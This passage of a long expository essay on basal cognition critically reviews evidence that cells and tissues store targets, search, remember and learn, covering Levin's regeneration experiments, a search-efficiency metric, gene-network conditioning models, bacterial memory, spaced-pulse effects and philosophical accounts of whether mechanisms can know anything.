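Outside critics have also pointed out that two-headed worms can arise spontaneously, though they were objecting to a different experiment, in which one of 15 worm fragments from the International Space Station grew two heads. Levin's laboratory replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that this is extremely rare. Spontaneous cases could matter in a sample of 15, but they can't explain two heads in a quarter of a sample of 593. The more serious limitation is that the findings of normal-looking worms with a hidden change and of a lasting reversal both come from Levin's laboratory, so replication elsewhere would be especially valuable.

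### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Tadpoles provide better evidence of correction. In 2012 Vandenberg, Levin and colleagues disrupted a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The tadpoles had a wide range of facial defects, some of which lessened over time. This happened before metamorphosis, which changes the shape of a frog's head anyway.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, examined whether tadpoles could also recover from other kinds of damage. They exposed embryos to alcohol or one of two drugs (thioridazine and ICI 118,551), or injected them with a *morpholino*, a synthetic molecule that here interfered with cartilage formation. They then compared young tadpoles with older ones that had not yet begun metamorphosis.

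| Treatment | Defect counted | Younger tadpoles | Older tadpoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed cartilage | Over 60% | 13% |
| Alcohol | Severely malformed cartilage | 24% | 12% |
| Morpholino | Any malformed cartilage | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

The thioridazine group improved most. The angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head was at first more than 10 degrees from normal, and later less than 3. The corners of the mouth became indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles. The eyes began too wide and recovered about two thirds of the way on average, although some tadpoles corrected one eye and not the other. Growth probably doesn't explain all of the nostrils' improvement. A misplaced nostril would look less misplaced on a bigger head even if it never moved back, but growth would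 have to more than triple the relevant distances to turn 10 degrees into 3.

Pinet and colleagues concluded from the ICI 118,551 group that tadpoles at this age can correct defects by reshaping existing cartilage but cannot make a missing piece.

The causes of the recovery are only partly clear. Thyroid hormone drives metamorphosis, but blocking its production did not stop the faces from recovering. In the thioridazine tadpoles, a gene for the hormone prolactin was three to five times as active as normal. Pergolide, a drug that should lower prolactin, stopped their nostrils but not their eyes from correcting. But thioridazine, the drug that caused the defects, also raises prolactin, so it may account for some of the increase. Two genes for enzymes that break down tissue during remodelling also became more active, but they did so in the ICI 118,551 group too, so these enzymes are not enough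 to produce a normal face.

A critic can explain the recovery without a stored target. Perhaps each part of the face grows until it is in balance with its neighbours, and a normal face is one arrangement in which all the parts balance. A moderately deformed face would then return to normal as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, while a face with missing cartilage would settle into a different stable state. This account fits the findings that some tadpoles corrected only one eye and that a drug affected nostrils but not eyes, but separate targets for separate organs would fit them equally well.

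To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to change the supposed target, which they could do by briefly altering the voltage pattern in a tadpole that already has a normal face. If the pattern stores the target, the face should remodel into the new shape and keep it after the treatment ends, but if the face is simply in balance, it should return to normal. The drug pergolide did shift the nostrils of tadpoles that had started with normal faces, so a normal face apparently needs upkeep. But the tadpoles were still in the drug while their faces changed, so the result does not show what would have happened after the drug was removed.

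Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory, which belongs to the same research centre at Tufts University as Levin's, ran the 2019 experiments. They are a partial replication by a second group, which used new treatments but worked at the same institution. Unrelated work by Rose and colleagues in 2015 adds some indirect support, as it found that the facial cartilage of ordinary *Xenopus* tadpoles becomes more uniform before metamorphosis.

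### Measuring the search

Chis-Ciure and Levin want to replace some of these disputes with a number. They treat a cell or tissue as searching for a goal and measure how much better it does than chance:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here *τ_agent* is the time or energy the system uses to reach the goal, and *τ_blind* is the average amount a random walk uses. At K = 0 the system does no better than chance, and each extra unit means it is ten times more efficient. Calculating K requires defining the possible states, the available moves and the time or energy each takes, the moves that physics forbids, and the goal. The random walker must have the same time or energy requirements and restrictions as the organism.

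The first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical attractant. Without a gradient, cells wander at a rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. The time a wandering cell needs to cover a given distance is roughly the square of that distance divided by this rate, so 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths, would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell in a gradient needs about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times more efficient and puts K between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common version of the formula halves the wandering time, which lowers K by only 0.3.

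In the second case, an experiment from Levin's laboratory, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) put planarians in barium chloride, which interferes with ion channels. About 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days. They then grew new heads that tolerated barium and had a normal shape by day 37. The worms lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so it was not a permanent genetic change. The tolerant heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, out of some 138,000 recorded sequences.

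Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, so K is about 21, and they were some 10²¹ times more efficient than blind search. (The paper also describes the saving as "ten-billion-fold", which does not match its calculation.)

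The number ten is an assumption, and nearly everything depends on it. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different results:

| Genes that must change together | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 110 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
| 20 | 6 × 10⁴² years | 43.7 |

If two genes were enough, a blind search would take about as long as the worms did. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because far more than ten genes changed. But one regulatory gene can alter the activity of hundreds of others, so the number of genes that changed is weak evidence of how many had to change independently. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, blind search would be a million times faster and K would fall by six. If one in every million combinations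 worked, blind search would take less than two weeks, which is faster than the worms.

Blind search is also a very weak baseline, because it never benefits from partial success. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings. If each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 100 tries, which gives K = 8 without any understanding of locks. A worm whose cells kept any change that relieved their stress could score very well in the same way. That ability would still be useful, but most of the score would come from how badly blind search does when many things have to be right at once.

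A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom much faster than a random walk over the bowl's surface would. Chis-Ciure and Levin could bring the marble's score back to zero by counting gravity as a restriction on the random walk. But then a critic could count the amoeba's chemistry as a restriction too. K also takes the goal as given, so it can't show that the system has that goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline, and argue that its merit is making such choices explicit.

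That is a fair defence of the amoeba result, where the baseline comes from measurements of real cells and changing the formula makes little difference. Nobody has measured a baseline for the worms, or shown that they searched at all. Barium might set off a built-in response to disturbed voltage, which adjusts the relevant channels in much the same way every time. Biologists could check by following gene activity in individual stem cells over the 37 days. If the cells try different changes and keep the ones that help, they are searching, and biologists can measure how efficiently. If they all make the same changes from the start, the worm was not searching among the 10²⁷ combinations.

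## When a physical trace is a memory

Some of the flatworms that Levin's group treated with octanol looked normal but carried a trace of the treatment in the voltage of their tails. The Moon's craters are also traces of its past. On Thoughtforms Life Podcast, McShea said his former colleagues thought every system has memory and would have said that "the moon remembers every asteroid impact". Solms asked whether that is what we mean by "memory".

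A physical trace needs more than later effects to count as a memory. Dust slides down the walls of a crater on the Moon, and another impact there would leave a different mark than it would on flat ground. An astronomer can use the crater to learn about the original impact, but the Moon does not use it. If any later effect were enough, everything with a past would have memories, including a dented car.

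### Three grades

McShea, Babcock, Solms and Levin ended up with three grades of memory. The lowest is a *record*, a lasting change left by a past event, which McShea compared to a stone tablet. Above it is *restorative memory*, in which a system returns to an earlier state after a disturbance. In Babcock's example, a dent in a car bumper is a record of the collision, but a bumper that returned to its original shape would show a memory of that shape. The highest grade is *forward-looking memory*, which Solms described as learning. A system has it when past successes and failures change how it acts later, so that it meets its needs better.

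Levin thinks the critical question is who interprets the trace. A record needs no reader, and any reader it has may be an outsider, such as an astronomer. Restoration needs a reader inside the system, but any process that pushes the system back counts as one. This requirement is easy to meet. A steel bumper can spring back without any special part that stores its shape, much as a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl. For forward-looking memory, whatever controls the system's behaviour must respond to the trace, and the trace must depend on how well earlier behaviour turned out.

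The usual working definition of memory, a trace that the system itself uses to guide what it does later, falls between the top two grades. It requires some part of the system to read the trace, but it doesn't require a measure of success. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors meet this definition because the cell uses them to time its tumbles, whether or not the tumbles lead to food.

McShea put DNA in the lowest grade, although Levin had argued that a growing embryo interprets its DNA, sometimes in new ways. Both can be right, because the grade depends on what interprets the DNA as well as on the molecule itself. DNA in a museum specimen is only a record that a geneticist can read, since the animal is dead and can no longer interpret it.

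Bacteria also use DNA to store information about viruses. *Walking droplets, swimming microbes* (2020) describes how a cell chops up an invading virus and inserts short fragments of it into one region of its chromosome. The cell later copies the fragments into RNA, which guides its enzymes to matching viruses. This trace is specific, the cell reads it, and it improves the cell's defences. The same paper lists biological memories that last from about a second to several years. How long a trace lasts has little to do with its grade as a memory, since the Moon's craters last longer than all of these but rank lower.

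Some biologists prefer a much looser definition. *Memory in Microbes* counts any history-dependent behaviour in bacteria as memory, "whether short or long term, controlled or incidental", and acknowledges that this may be controversial. This definition is useful because history dependence is easy to measure. But a rusty hinge's behaviour also depends on its history, so the definition cannot settle whether a cell has anything that a hinge lacks.

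### A switch that stays on

Many biologists look for cellular memory in circuits with two stable states. In *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network*, a circuit has memory if a signal moves it to a second steady state and it stays there after the signal has gone. A protein that boosts its own production can do this:

dx/dt = s + 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

Here *x* is the amount of protein and *s* is a signal from outside. The middle term is the protein's boost to its own production, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The last term is the rate at which the protein breaks down. (The units are arbitrary.)

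With no signal, *x* stays constant only where production equals breakdown. One such value is x = 0. Dividing by *x* gives x² − 2.5x + 1 = 0 for the others, so x = 0.5 or x = 2. The value 0.5 is a threshold. Breakdown exceeds production just below it, so the protein disappears, and production exceeds breakdown just above it, so the protein level rises to 2.

Suppose the circuit starts at 0 and receives a signal of s = 0.5, for either one or two units of time.

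| Time | *x* after a pulse of 1 unit | *x* after a pulse of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The short pulse ends before the protein level reaches the threshold, so its effect fades. The longer pulse raises the level past the threshold, and the level then stays at 2 for good.

The protein level is a record, since anyone who finds it at 2 can infer that there was once a long enough pulse. The record is crude, because a pulse of 20 units would leave the same level as a pulse of 2 units. The circuit also has restorative memory. If something destroys half the protein, *x* falls from 2 to 1 and climbs back. The reader here is the machinery that makes the protein, which works faster when more protein is present. But the circuit returns only to the state the last large signal left it in, so after the longer pulse,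 nothing in the circuit would bring *x* back to 0.

The switch alone does not reach the third grade, because the equation contains no action or measure of success. A cell could use such a switch by having the protein control an enzyme that digests a particular sugar. The switch would then guide what the cell does, but it would stay on even if the sugar never came back. To have forward-looking memory in Solms's sense, the cell would also need a way to change the switch based on the results.

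### Conditioning without new connections

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog that heard a sound whenever it got food learned to salivate at the sound alone. Neuroscientists usually attribute this learning to changes in the connections between neurons. The switch shows how a network with fixed connections could do something similar.

Suppose that a food signal turns on a response directly, that a neutral signal turns it on only if *x* is above 1, and that each signal adds 0.25 to *s*. If either signal comes alone for two units of time, *x* rises from 0 to only about 0.33 and then falls back. If they come together, *s* is 0.5 and *x* goes to 2, as in the table. From then on, the neutral signal produces the response by itself. The equation is the same, and only the value of *x* has changed.

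Hoel, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, looked for such effects in models of *gene regulatory networks*, sets of genes whose products turn one another up or down. Each gene in those models was either on or off. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, then tested 35 published models in which the amounts vary continuously, including models of protein pathways.

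They tried every way of assigning Pavlov's three roles to molecules in a network: a stimulus that already affects the response, a neutral stimulus that does not, and the response. To stimulate a molecule, they held it at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum. They counted a response if the third molecule's average level at least doubled or halved. After checking that the neutral stimulus had no effect, they applied both stimuli together, then the neutral one alone. If it now changed the response, the network had an *associative memory*.

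They also tested for simpler kinds of memory, including a response that persists after a single stimulus, as in the switch. Of the 35 networks, 31 had some kind of memory, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks than in 500 random ones with similar numbers of connections. This is some evidence that not all networks share the effect, though Levin says it is hard to generate random networks without bias.

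The memories had limits. Of the 30 networks that could hold a response after a single stimulus, 12 lost more than half of these memories over long periods, and eight lost all of them. A dog can learn about a bell and later about a whistle, but when Biswas and colleagues trained one association and then a second, every network lost both, including the random ones. Training both at once worked in only two of the biological networks, compared with about half of the random ones.

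An association also has to depend on the two stimuli being paired. Sometimes the stimulus that already triggers the response can change a network so that the neutral stimulus triggers it too, even though the two never occurred together. Biswas and colleagues call this *transfer memory* and test for it separately. A circuit with transfer memory would otherwise pass the associative test as well, so the fairest count of associations would exclude it.

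These are all simulations of networks in isolation, and Biswas and colleagues say that real cells may behave differently. A hundredfold stimulus is also extreme, although about half of the models kept the same number of memories with weaker stimuli. In *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013) had also used a model to suggest that single cells may learn associations through genes with two stable states. The same training still needs to be tried in a living cell.

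### Where the network keeps the memory

Reviewers of both of Levin's papers asked where the memory could be if no connection changes, and according to Levin, one reviewer declared it impossible. In *Conversation #2 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, Watson explains that such a network has several *attractors*, patterns of activity that it settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Two molecules can affect each other differently in different attractors, and training moves the network from one attractor to another. So the memory is in the amounts of the molecules, as it is in the value of *x* in the switch.

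Levin compares this to a *flip-flop*, a computer circuit that stores one bit. Someone who took out its electrons and examined them one by one would find them all unchanged and might conclude that the circuit had stored nothing. The comparison answers the reviewer's complaint, because a trace has to be a physical change but not necessarily a change in the wiring.

A chemist can find a trace without knowing what it records. Measuring x = 2 in the switch, for example, does not show that the network now responds to a neutral signal unless the chemist also knows how that signal acts. Fields suggests looking for proteins that are almost entirely in their active form, since these could hold a network in a new state for some time. He and Levin agree that such a search might show that a network had learned something without showing what. Levin adds that finding out may require stimulating the network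 or a simulation of it. The difficulty of decoding the memory is no reason to think the network understands its contents.

In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) have since studied how training affects the way a network acts as a whole. This is a separate question from where the network stores the association.

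### Bacteria after feast and famine

Living bacteria provide better evidence that a cell's history affects its behavior, but weaker evidence of associations. *Emergent Simplicities in the Living Histories of Individual Cells* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of adaptation. In *elastic* adaptation, a cell changes when its conditions change and changes back when they do, so it needs no memory. In *plastic* adaptation, cells in the same conditions behave differently because they or their ancestors had different histories. To tell whether a cell's slow growth in poor food involves memory, researchers therefore have to compare it with another cell in the same food.

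In *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, Lambert and Kussell (2014) switched *E. coli* back and forth between the sugars glucose and lactose. A cell new to lactose usually stops growing for a while as it makes the proteins needed to use it. Cells that had recently lived on lactose had much shorter delays because they had inherited some of these proteins. The benefit was large when the sugar changed every one to ten generations. This makes sense because each division halves the amount of a stable protein that the cell has stopped making, so after ten divisions only about a thousandth is left.

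Lambert and Kussell call this *phenotypic memory*. They also found a *response memory*, in which the cells kept making the proteins for a while after the lactose was gone.

The inherited proteins improve later action, but it is unclear whether the cell reads them as a trace. A carpenter whose workshop still holds the tools from the last job can start the next one sooner, even without remembering the last job. Likewise, the leftover proteins speed up lactose use by performing their ordinary function. Response memory is a better candidate because there the past changes what the cell makes next.

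The experiment by Kratz, Si and colleagues, published in *PRX Life* in 2026, goes further because cells from faster food cycles adapted faster, so the pattern of past changes mattered. Kratz told Carnegie Mellon University that telling frequencies apart takes "a more complex memory than anyone had demonstrated before". *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments* reports that the cells adapted on several timescales at once, and explains this with an unusual rule for how the influence of past conditions fades.

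In the simplest kind of fading, the influence of an event shrinks by the same fraction every hour. Its weight after a time *t* is proportional to e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the speed. Under a *power law*, the weight is proportional to t^(−α) instead, so it falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For example, between the first hour and the tenth, the exponential weight falls by a factor of about 8,100 if τ is one hour, while the power-law weight falls by a factor of only ten if α = 1. A cell with power-law memory can therefore respond to the last few minutes and still carry some influence from much earlier.

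The team proposes that this pattern comes from the cell's ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. In their model, different ribosomes readjust at different speeds after the food changes. Each response fades exponentially, but the sum of many fast and slow exponentials can look like a power law. *Multi-timescale adaptation and emergent learning in single bacterial cells*, a conference abstract on the same work, also traces the memory to differences in ribosome activity. The model predicted a trade-off between growing as fast as possible and adapting quickly, which the team then confirmed by giving cells pulses of nutrients.

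This shows history dependence in the plastic sense, and the prediction gives some reason to trust the model. A sceptic could still say that a cell in fast cycles never has time to dismantle its rich-food machinery, so it has less to rebuild. An experiment could test this by matching cells from fast and slow cycles for growth rate and number of ribosomes just before a change of food. If the cells from fast cycles still adapted faster, something other than leftover machinery would have to cause the difference.

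*A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure* (Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov, 2021) models a simple generalisation of a common metabolic circuit, in which a pathway's product slows its own production. In the model, the generalised circuit can learn statistical features of a changing environment. A bacterium with such a circuit could adjust to how its conditions tend to vary, as well as to its current conditions. Experiments like those of Kratz and Si could test whether *E. coli* does this.

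### Spaced pulses in human cells

Hermann Ebbinghaus first documented the *spacing effect*, the advantage of spreading study over several sessions, and researchers have since found it in many animals. Kukushkin and colleagues looked for it in single cells, starting with a cell line from a human neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve tissue.

The researchers gave the cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. CREB, a protein that helps neurons form long-term memories, controlled the new gene, so the amount of luciferase showed how active CREB-controlled genes were. Because the researchers chose a form of luciferase that breaks down quickly, any present a day later must have been made recently.

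The cells received pulses of the drugs TPA and forskolin, together or separately, in place of lessons. These drugs activate enzymes that neurons also use when they form memories. Some cells received four three-minute pulses ten minutes apart, and others received one 12-minute pulse. The total exposure was the same, but after 24 hours the cells given spaced pulses had significantly more luciferase.

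The difference between one pulse and four grew over time. With both drugs, four pulses produced about 1.4 times as much luciferase as one pulse after four hours, and 2.8 times as much after 24. With TPA alone, one pulse left luciferase 29 per cent above the level in untreated cells after 24 hours, and four pulses left it 391 per cent above. Kukushkin and colleagues compare this to Ebbinghaus's finding that repetition both strengthens memory and slows forgetting.

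Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Two TPA pulses, timed to match the first and last of the four, did not produce a lasting response, so the length of the session was not enough.
- A drug that blocks CREB removed the advantage of spacing almost completely. Prolonged blocking of ERK, an enzyme that acts on CREB, reduced it.
- Cells of the HEK293 line, which came from an embryonic kidney, also responded more strongly to spaced pulses of TPA.

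The kidney cells matter because neuroblastoma cells have some properties of neurons. But the kidney cells may be closer to the nervous system than their name suggests, since Gerry Shaw and colleagues reported in 2002 that this kidney line makes several proteins typical of neurons. Kukushkin's team did not randomise the experiments, and the people giving the pulses knew which treatment each cell was receiving.

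A slow chemical step could easily produce a spacing effect. Suppose that a drug uses up some molecule in the first three minutes and the cell needs ten minutes to replace it. The other nine minutes of a long pulse would then have little further effect. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for the spacing effect, *habituation* (responding less to a repeated stimulus) and *sensitisation* (responding more). A simple cause does not make the cellular effect less real, since the effect in neurons may have a similar cause, but it does make a spacing effect weak evidence for anything more elaborate.

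*Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study, concludes that there is "a deep continuity of learning across all cell types". The experiment supports continuity in how cells respond to the timing of signals. But luciferase is of no use to a kidney cell, and in the experiment only the researchers, who measured its light, used it as a record. Quanta Magazine describes single cells as keeping records of experience "for what appear to be adaptive purposes", but nobody has shown what these cells gained. CREB also controls many of the cell's own genes, so the pulses may have changed the cell's behaviour too. Kukushkin and colleagues left open whether one round of pulses alters the response to the next. If it does, the cells would be using the trace themselves.

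### Peas, slime moulds and *Stentor*

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported Pavlovian conditioning in pea seedlings. They grew the peas in Y-shaped mazes and ran a fan before turning on a light, over three days of training. The fan and light were on the same arm for some seedlings and on opposite arms for others. When the seedlings reached the fork, the team ran the fan without the light. Most trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan's position predicted light, whereas the fan did not affect untrained ones. Putting the fan and light on opposite arms was a good control, because a simple attraction to moving air would have made those seedlings grow toward the fan instead.

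Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and scored the results without knowing which training each plant had received. He found no evidence that the peas had learned. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Differences in the set-up may have hidden a real effect, but an effect that depends so closely on one laboratory's conditions is weak support for such a surprising claim. Markel's larger, blinded study deserves more weight until someone else reproduces the original result.

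The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and usually avoids places already covered in slime. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes a test in which a U-shaped barrier stood between the slime mould and a source of sugar, so it had to move away from the sugar to get out. In one condition, the researchers coated the whole surface with slime beforehand so that the slime mould could not distinguish its own trail. This removed the information in the trail while leaving the organism intact.

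The slime trail is like a footprint in mud, except that the organism that left it also uses it. The trail meets the working definition of memory if it counts as part of the system, but it doesn't meet Baluška and Levin's stricter definition, which requires the change to be inside the organism. Other slime moulds can also respond to the trail. Reid reports that they avoid areas explored by starved members of the same clone but are attracted to areas explored by well-fed ones.

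The best-supported claim about memory in *Stentor* is that it habituates to harmless taps, which involves only one kind of stimulus. The main alternative explanation is fatigue. A cell is not simply worn out if it ignores gentle taps but still contracts when someone taps harder.

### Whether psychologists would call it learning

Some critics, including Loy and colleagues, doubt that learning in plants and microbes resembles the kind psychologists study. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, they object that there is no "irrefutable" evidence of even a remote similarity. That standard seems too high, since much research on animals would also fail it. But the critics are right that a change in behaviour after training can have many causes. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025) likewise warns that studies of memory and learning need controls for many factors that could produce false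 positives.

Psychologists have standard ways of ruling out most of these, and experimenters could apply them to cells:

| Possible cause other than an association | Control | Result if there is an association |
|---|---|---|
| One stimulus makes the cell respond to anything | Give the same stimuli at unrelated times | Only paired training works |
| The cell already favours one stimulus | Swap which stimulus goes with the reward | The response follows the pairing |
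| Training changed the surroundings | Test in fresh fluid or a clean dish | The effect remains |
| The experimenter saw what they hoped to see | Score without knowing the training | The effect remains |

Gelber's *Paramecium* experiments had a problem with the third row, because leftover bacteria could have attracted the cells. Markel's study addressed the last row. Pavlov's dogs also stopped salivating at a sound if it kept coming without food. This loss of a response is called *extinction*, and the switch described above cannot do it, because the neutral signal can never turn *x* off. A gene network that could unlearn an association when it stopped being useful would be much more like an animal.

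Biswas and colleagues would reply that they defined memory by what it does, which is to let past experience change future behaviour in a specific way. On this definition, the physical change behind this can be in a synapse or in the amount of a protein. That answers the objection that memory requires neurons, but not Loy and colleagues' doubt about similarity, since two systems can meet the same broad definition and have little else in common.

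Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply by comparing basal cognition with research on how development evolved. Biologists have studied development without ever agreeing on a definition of it. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr once thought the search for matching genes in distantly related animals was "quite futile". Biologists then found that many animal groups share the *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail. Later research on learning in cells might similarly prove its critics wrong.

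However, biologists could compare the DNA sequences of *Hox* genes in flies and mice, while two learning curves can have the same shape for unrelated reasons. The closest equivalent in this field is probably the shared machinery of CREB and ERK, so the kidney-cell result is more interesting than another gene circuit that merely behaves like a memory. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims themselves warn that finding shared mechanisms is only a first step and doubt that it will transform cognitive science.

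Evidence for the highest grade of memory is the hardest to find. Babcock mentioned jellyfish that learn to avoid rods after running into them, which is what Solms means by learning from failure. But Babcock was wrong to suggest that they do this without anything like neural activity. Jellyfish have neurons, though no central brain.

On the podcast, Levin described an unpublished experiment that comes closer. His group inserted a gene for an ion channel that depolarises the cell, and within about 24 hours the cells had turned the gene off. Levin asks how a cell could tell which of perhaps 20,000 genes was causing the problem. Perhaps it couldn't, and cells tend to shut down foreign genes whether or not they do harm. Inserting a harmless gene in the same way would test this. If the cells left the harmless gene on, researchers could reactivate the harmful one later and see whether the cells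 shut it down faster the second time.

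## Whether a mechanism can know anything

Whether a cell can know which of its genes is harming it depends partly on what "know" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

Something can *carry information*, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. It can *represent* something, which means it can be wrong, as a map is when it shows a lake where there is none. Tree rings are never wrong, although people can misread them. A person can also have a *justified belief*, which is a belief she holds for good reasons. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified belief that is also true.

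Biologists who write that a cell "knows" something usually seem to mean that it carries information and uses it. A cell in an embryo "knows" where it is in the sense that the concentration of a signalling molecule varies with position and affects which genes the cell turns on. Levin's account of regeneration also seems to require representation, because a tissue that compares its present shape with a target needs a signal of its present shape, and that signal could be wrong. Biologists rarely mention justified belief in this context, and Sims's list of the basic capacities researchers look for in organisms without neurons does not include knowledge.

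### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that even a simple thermostat could have beliefs. He allowed it three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. In his view, the thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language.

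McCarthy agreed that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat, and chose it because a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves. He thought ascribing a belief to a machine was legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, though the cause turned out to be a stuck valve. He would even say that a thermostat knew the room was cold after someone had cut its wires to the furnace, since this would help whoever came to fix it. An *E. coli* cell without CheY is in much the same position, because its record of the attractant no longer affects its swimming.

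In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle held that any theory that attributes beliefs to a thermostat must be wrong, because the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. He said he was asserting this without argument, but he pointed out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that a science of the mind should be able to distinguish minds from livers. In his view, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools serve human purposes, which makes it natural to describe them in terms of our own mental states.

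McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had not ascribed beliefs to every machine. He would ascribe them only where doing so best expresses what someone knows about a system. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand why the furnace shuts off. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody needs a number system to deal with a single object.

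Searle's starting facts don't help much with cells, because whether cells know anything is the point in dispute. His explanation of the metaphor also fits doors better than bacteria, which evolved without serving anyone's purposes. But McCarthy's candle story would help the child just as much if the thermostat had no beliefs. McCarthy also expected that careful criteria would rarely allow two very different sets of beliefs to fit equally well, just as a long coded message rarely has two solutions. The thermostat that wants the room to be far from 20 degrees and believes that the heater cools it looks like a second solution, no more complicated than the usual one. McCarthy (1983) later admitted that it was hard to be rigorous about whether a machine "knows", since people understand human mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming".

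### Information and the problem of error

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge without assuming a mind that already interprets things. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts with a definition. A signal *r* carries the information that something is F if

P(F | r, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was not certain before. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the tank cannot be empty.

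Dretske had several reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information at 0.91 each without carrying both together, since their joint probability might be only 0.83. A message could also be lost along a chain of copies even though each copying step met the 0.9 threshold. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones doesn't know that it is red without looking. To keep the definition from ruling out all information, Dretske treated background conditions such as the stiffness of the gauge's spring as fixed, ignoring the possibility that the spring might suddenly go soft.

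Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. He doesn't require justification, because a person can know there is wine left in a bottle just by seeing it. He wanted a definition that at least allowed frogs and dogs to know things. But he also thought that recognising something means discarding information, as a program that recognises the letter A has to ignore its size and colour. *E. coli* discards a little information in this way. Aspartate and serine bind to different receptors, but both make CheA less active, so the signal to the motors does not show which one the cell has detected.

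The bacterium still falls far short of Dretske's definition. In a shallow gradient it acquires a hundredth of a bit each second. Even if all of that were about whether it is heading up or down, one second's worth would raise the chance of a correct guess only from 50 to about 56 per cent. So the cell has a little information in the engineer's statistical sense, but in Dretske's sense it usually has none about which way it is going. A sudden large dose of attractant comes closer to meeting the definition, because it changes CheA's activity much more than random noise does.

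A second problem applies to people as well as bacteria. On Dretske's definition, information cannot be false. He compared "false information" to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a belief must be more than a state that carries information. A looser definition, on which a mental state means whatever causes it, does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the looser definition, her mental state means "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. Any other animal she mistook for a cat would also become part of the meaning.

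Dretske's first solution relied on learning. A child who learns the word "bird" from examples develops a brain structure whose role is to carry the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers the same structure, the child has a false belief. This solution can't apply to *E. coli*, which inherits its receptors and does not learn what they are for.

### Error through biological function

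Dretske later turned to biological function. Feser (2010) illustrates this with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, people still take the ring to mean that someone is at the door, because that is what a doorbell is for. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs can provide functions without anyone assigning them. A state could then represent whatever its function is to indicate, and be wrong when it fails to indicate it.

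His example was marine bacteria that contain *magnetosomes*, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards the north, so these bacteria swim down into water with little oxygen. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and a bar magnet held nearby can kill them by leading them up into water that contains more of it. Whether this is an error depends on what the magnetosomes are for. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly and the bacteria are merely unlucky, but if it is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have done so incorrectly.

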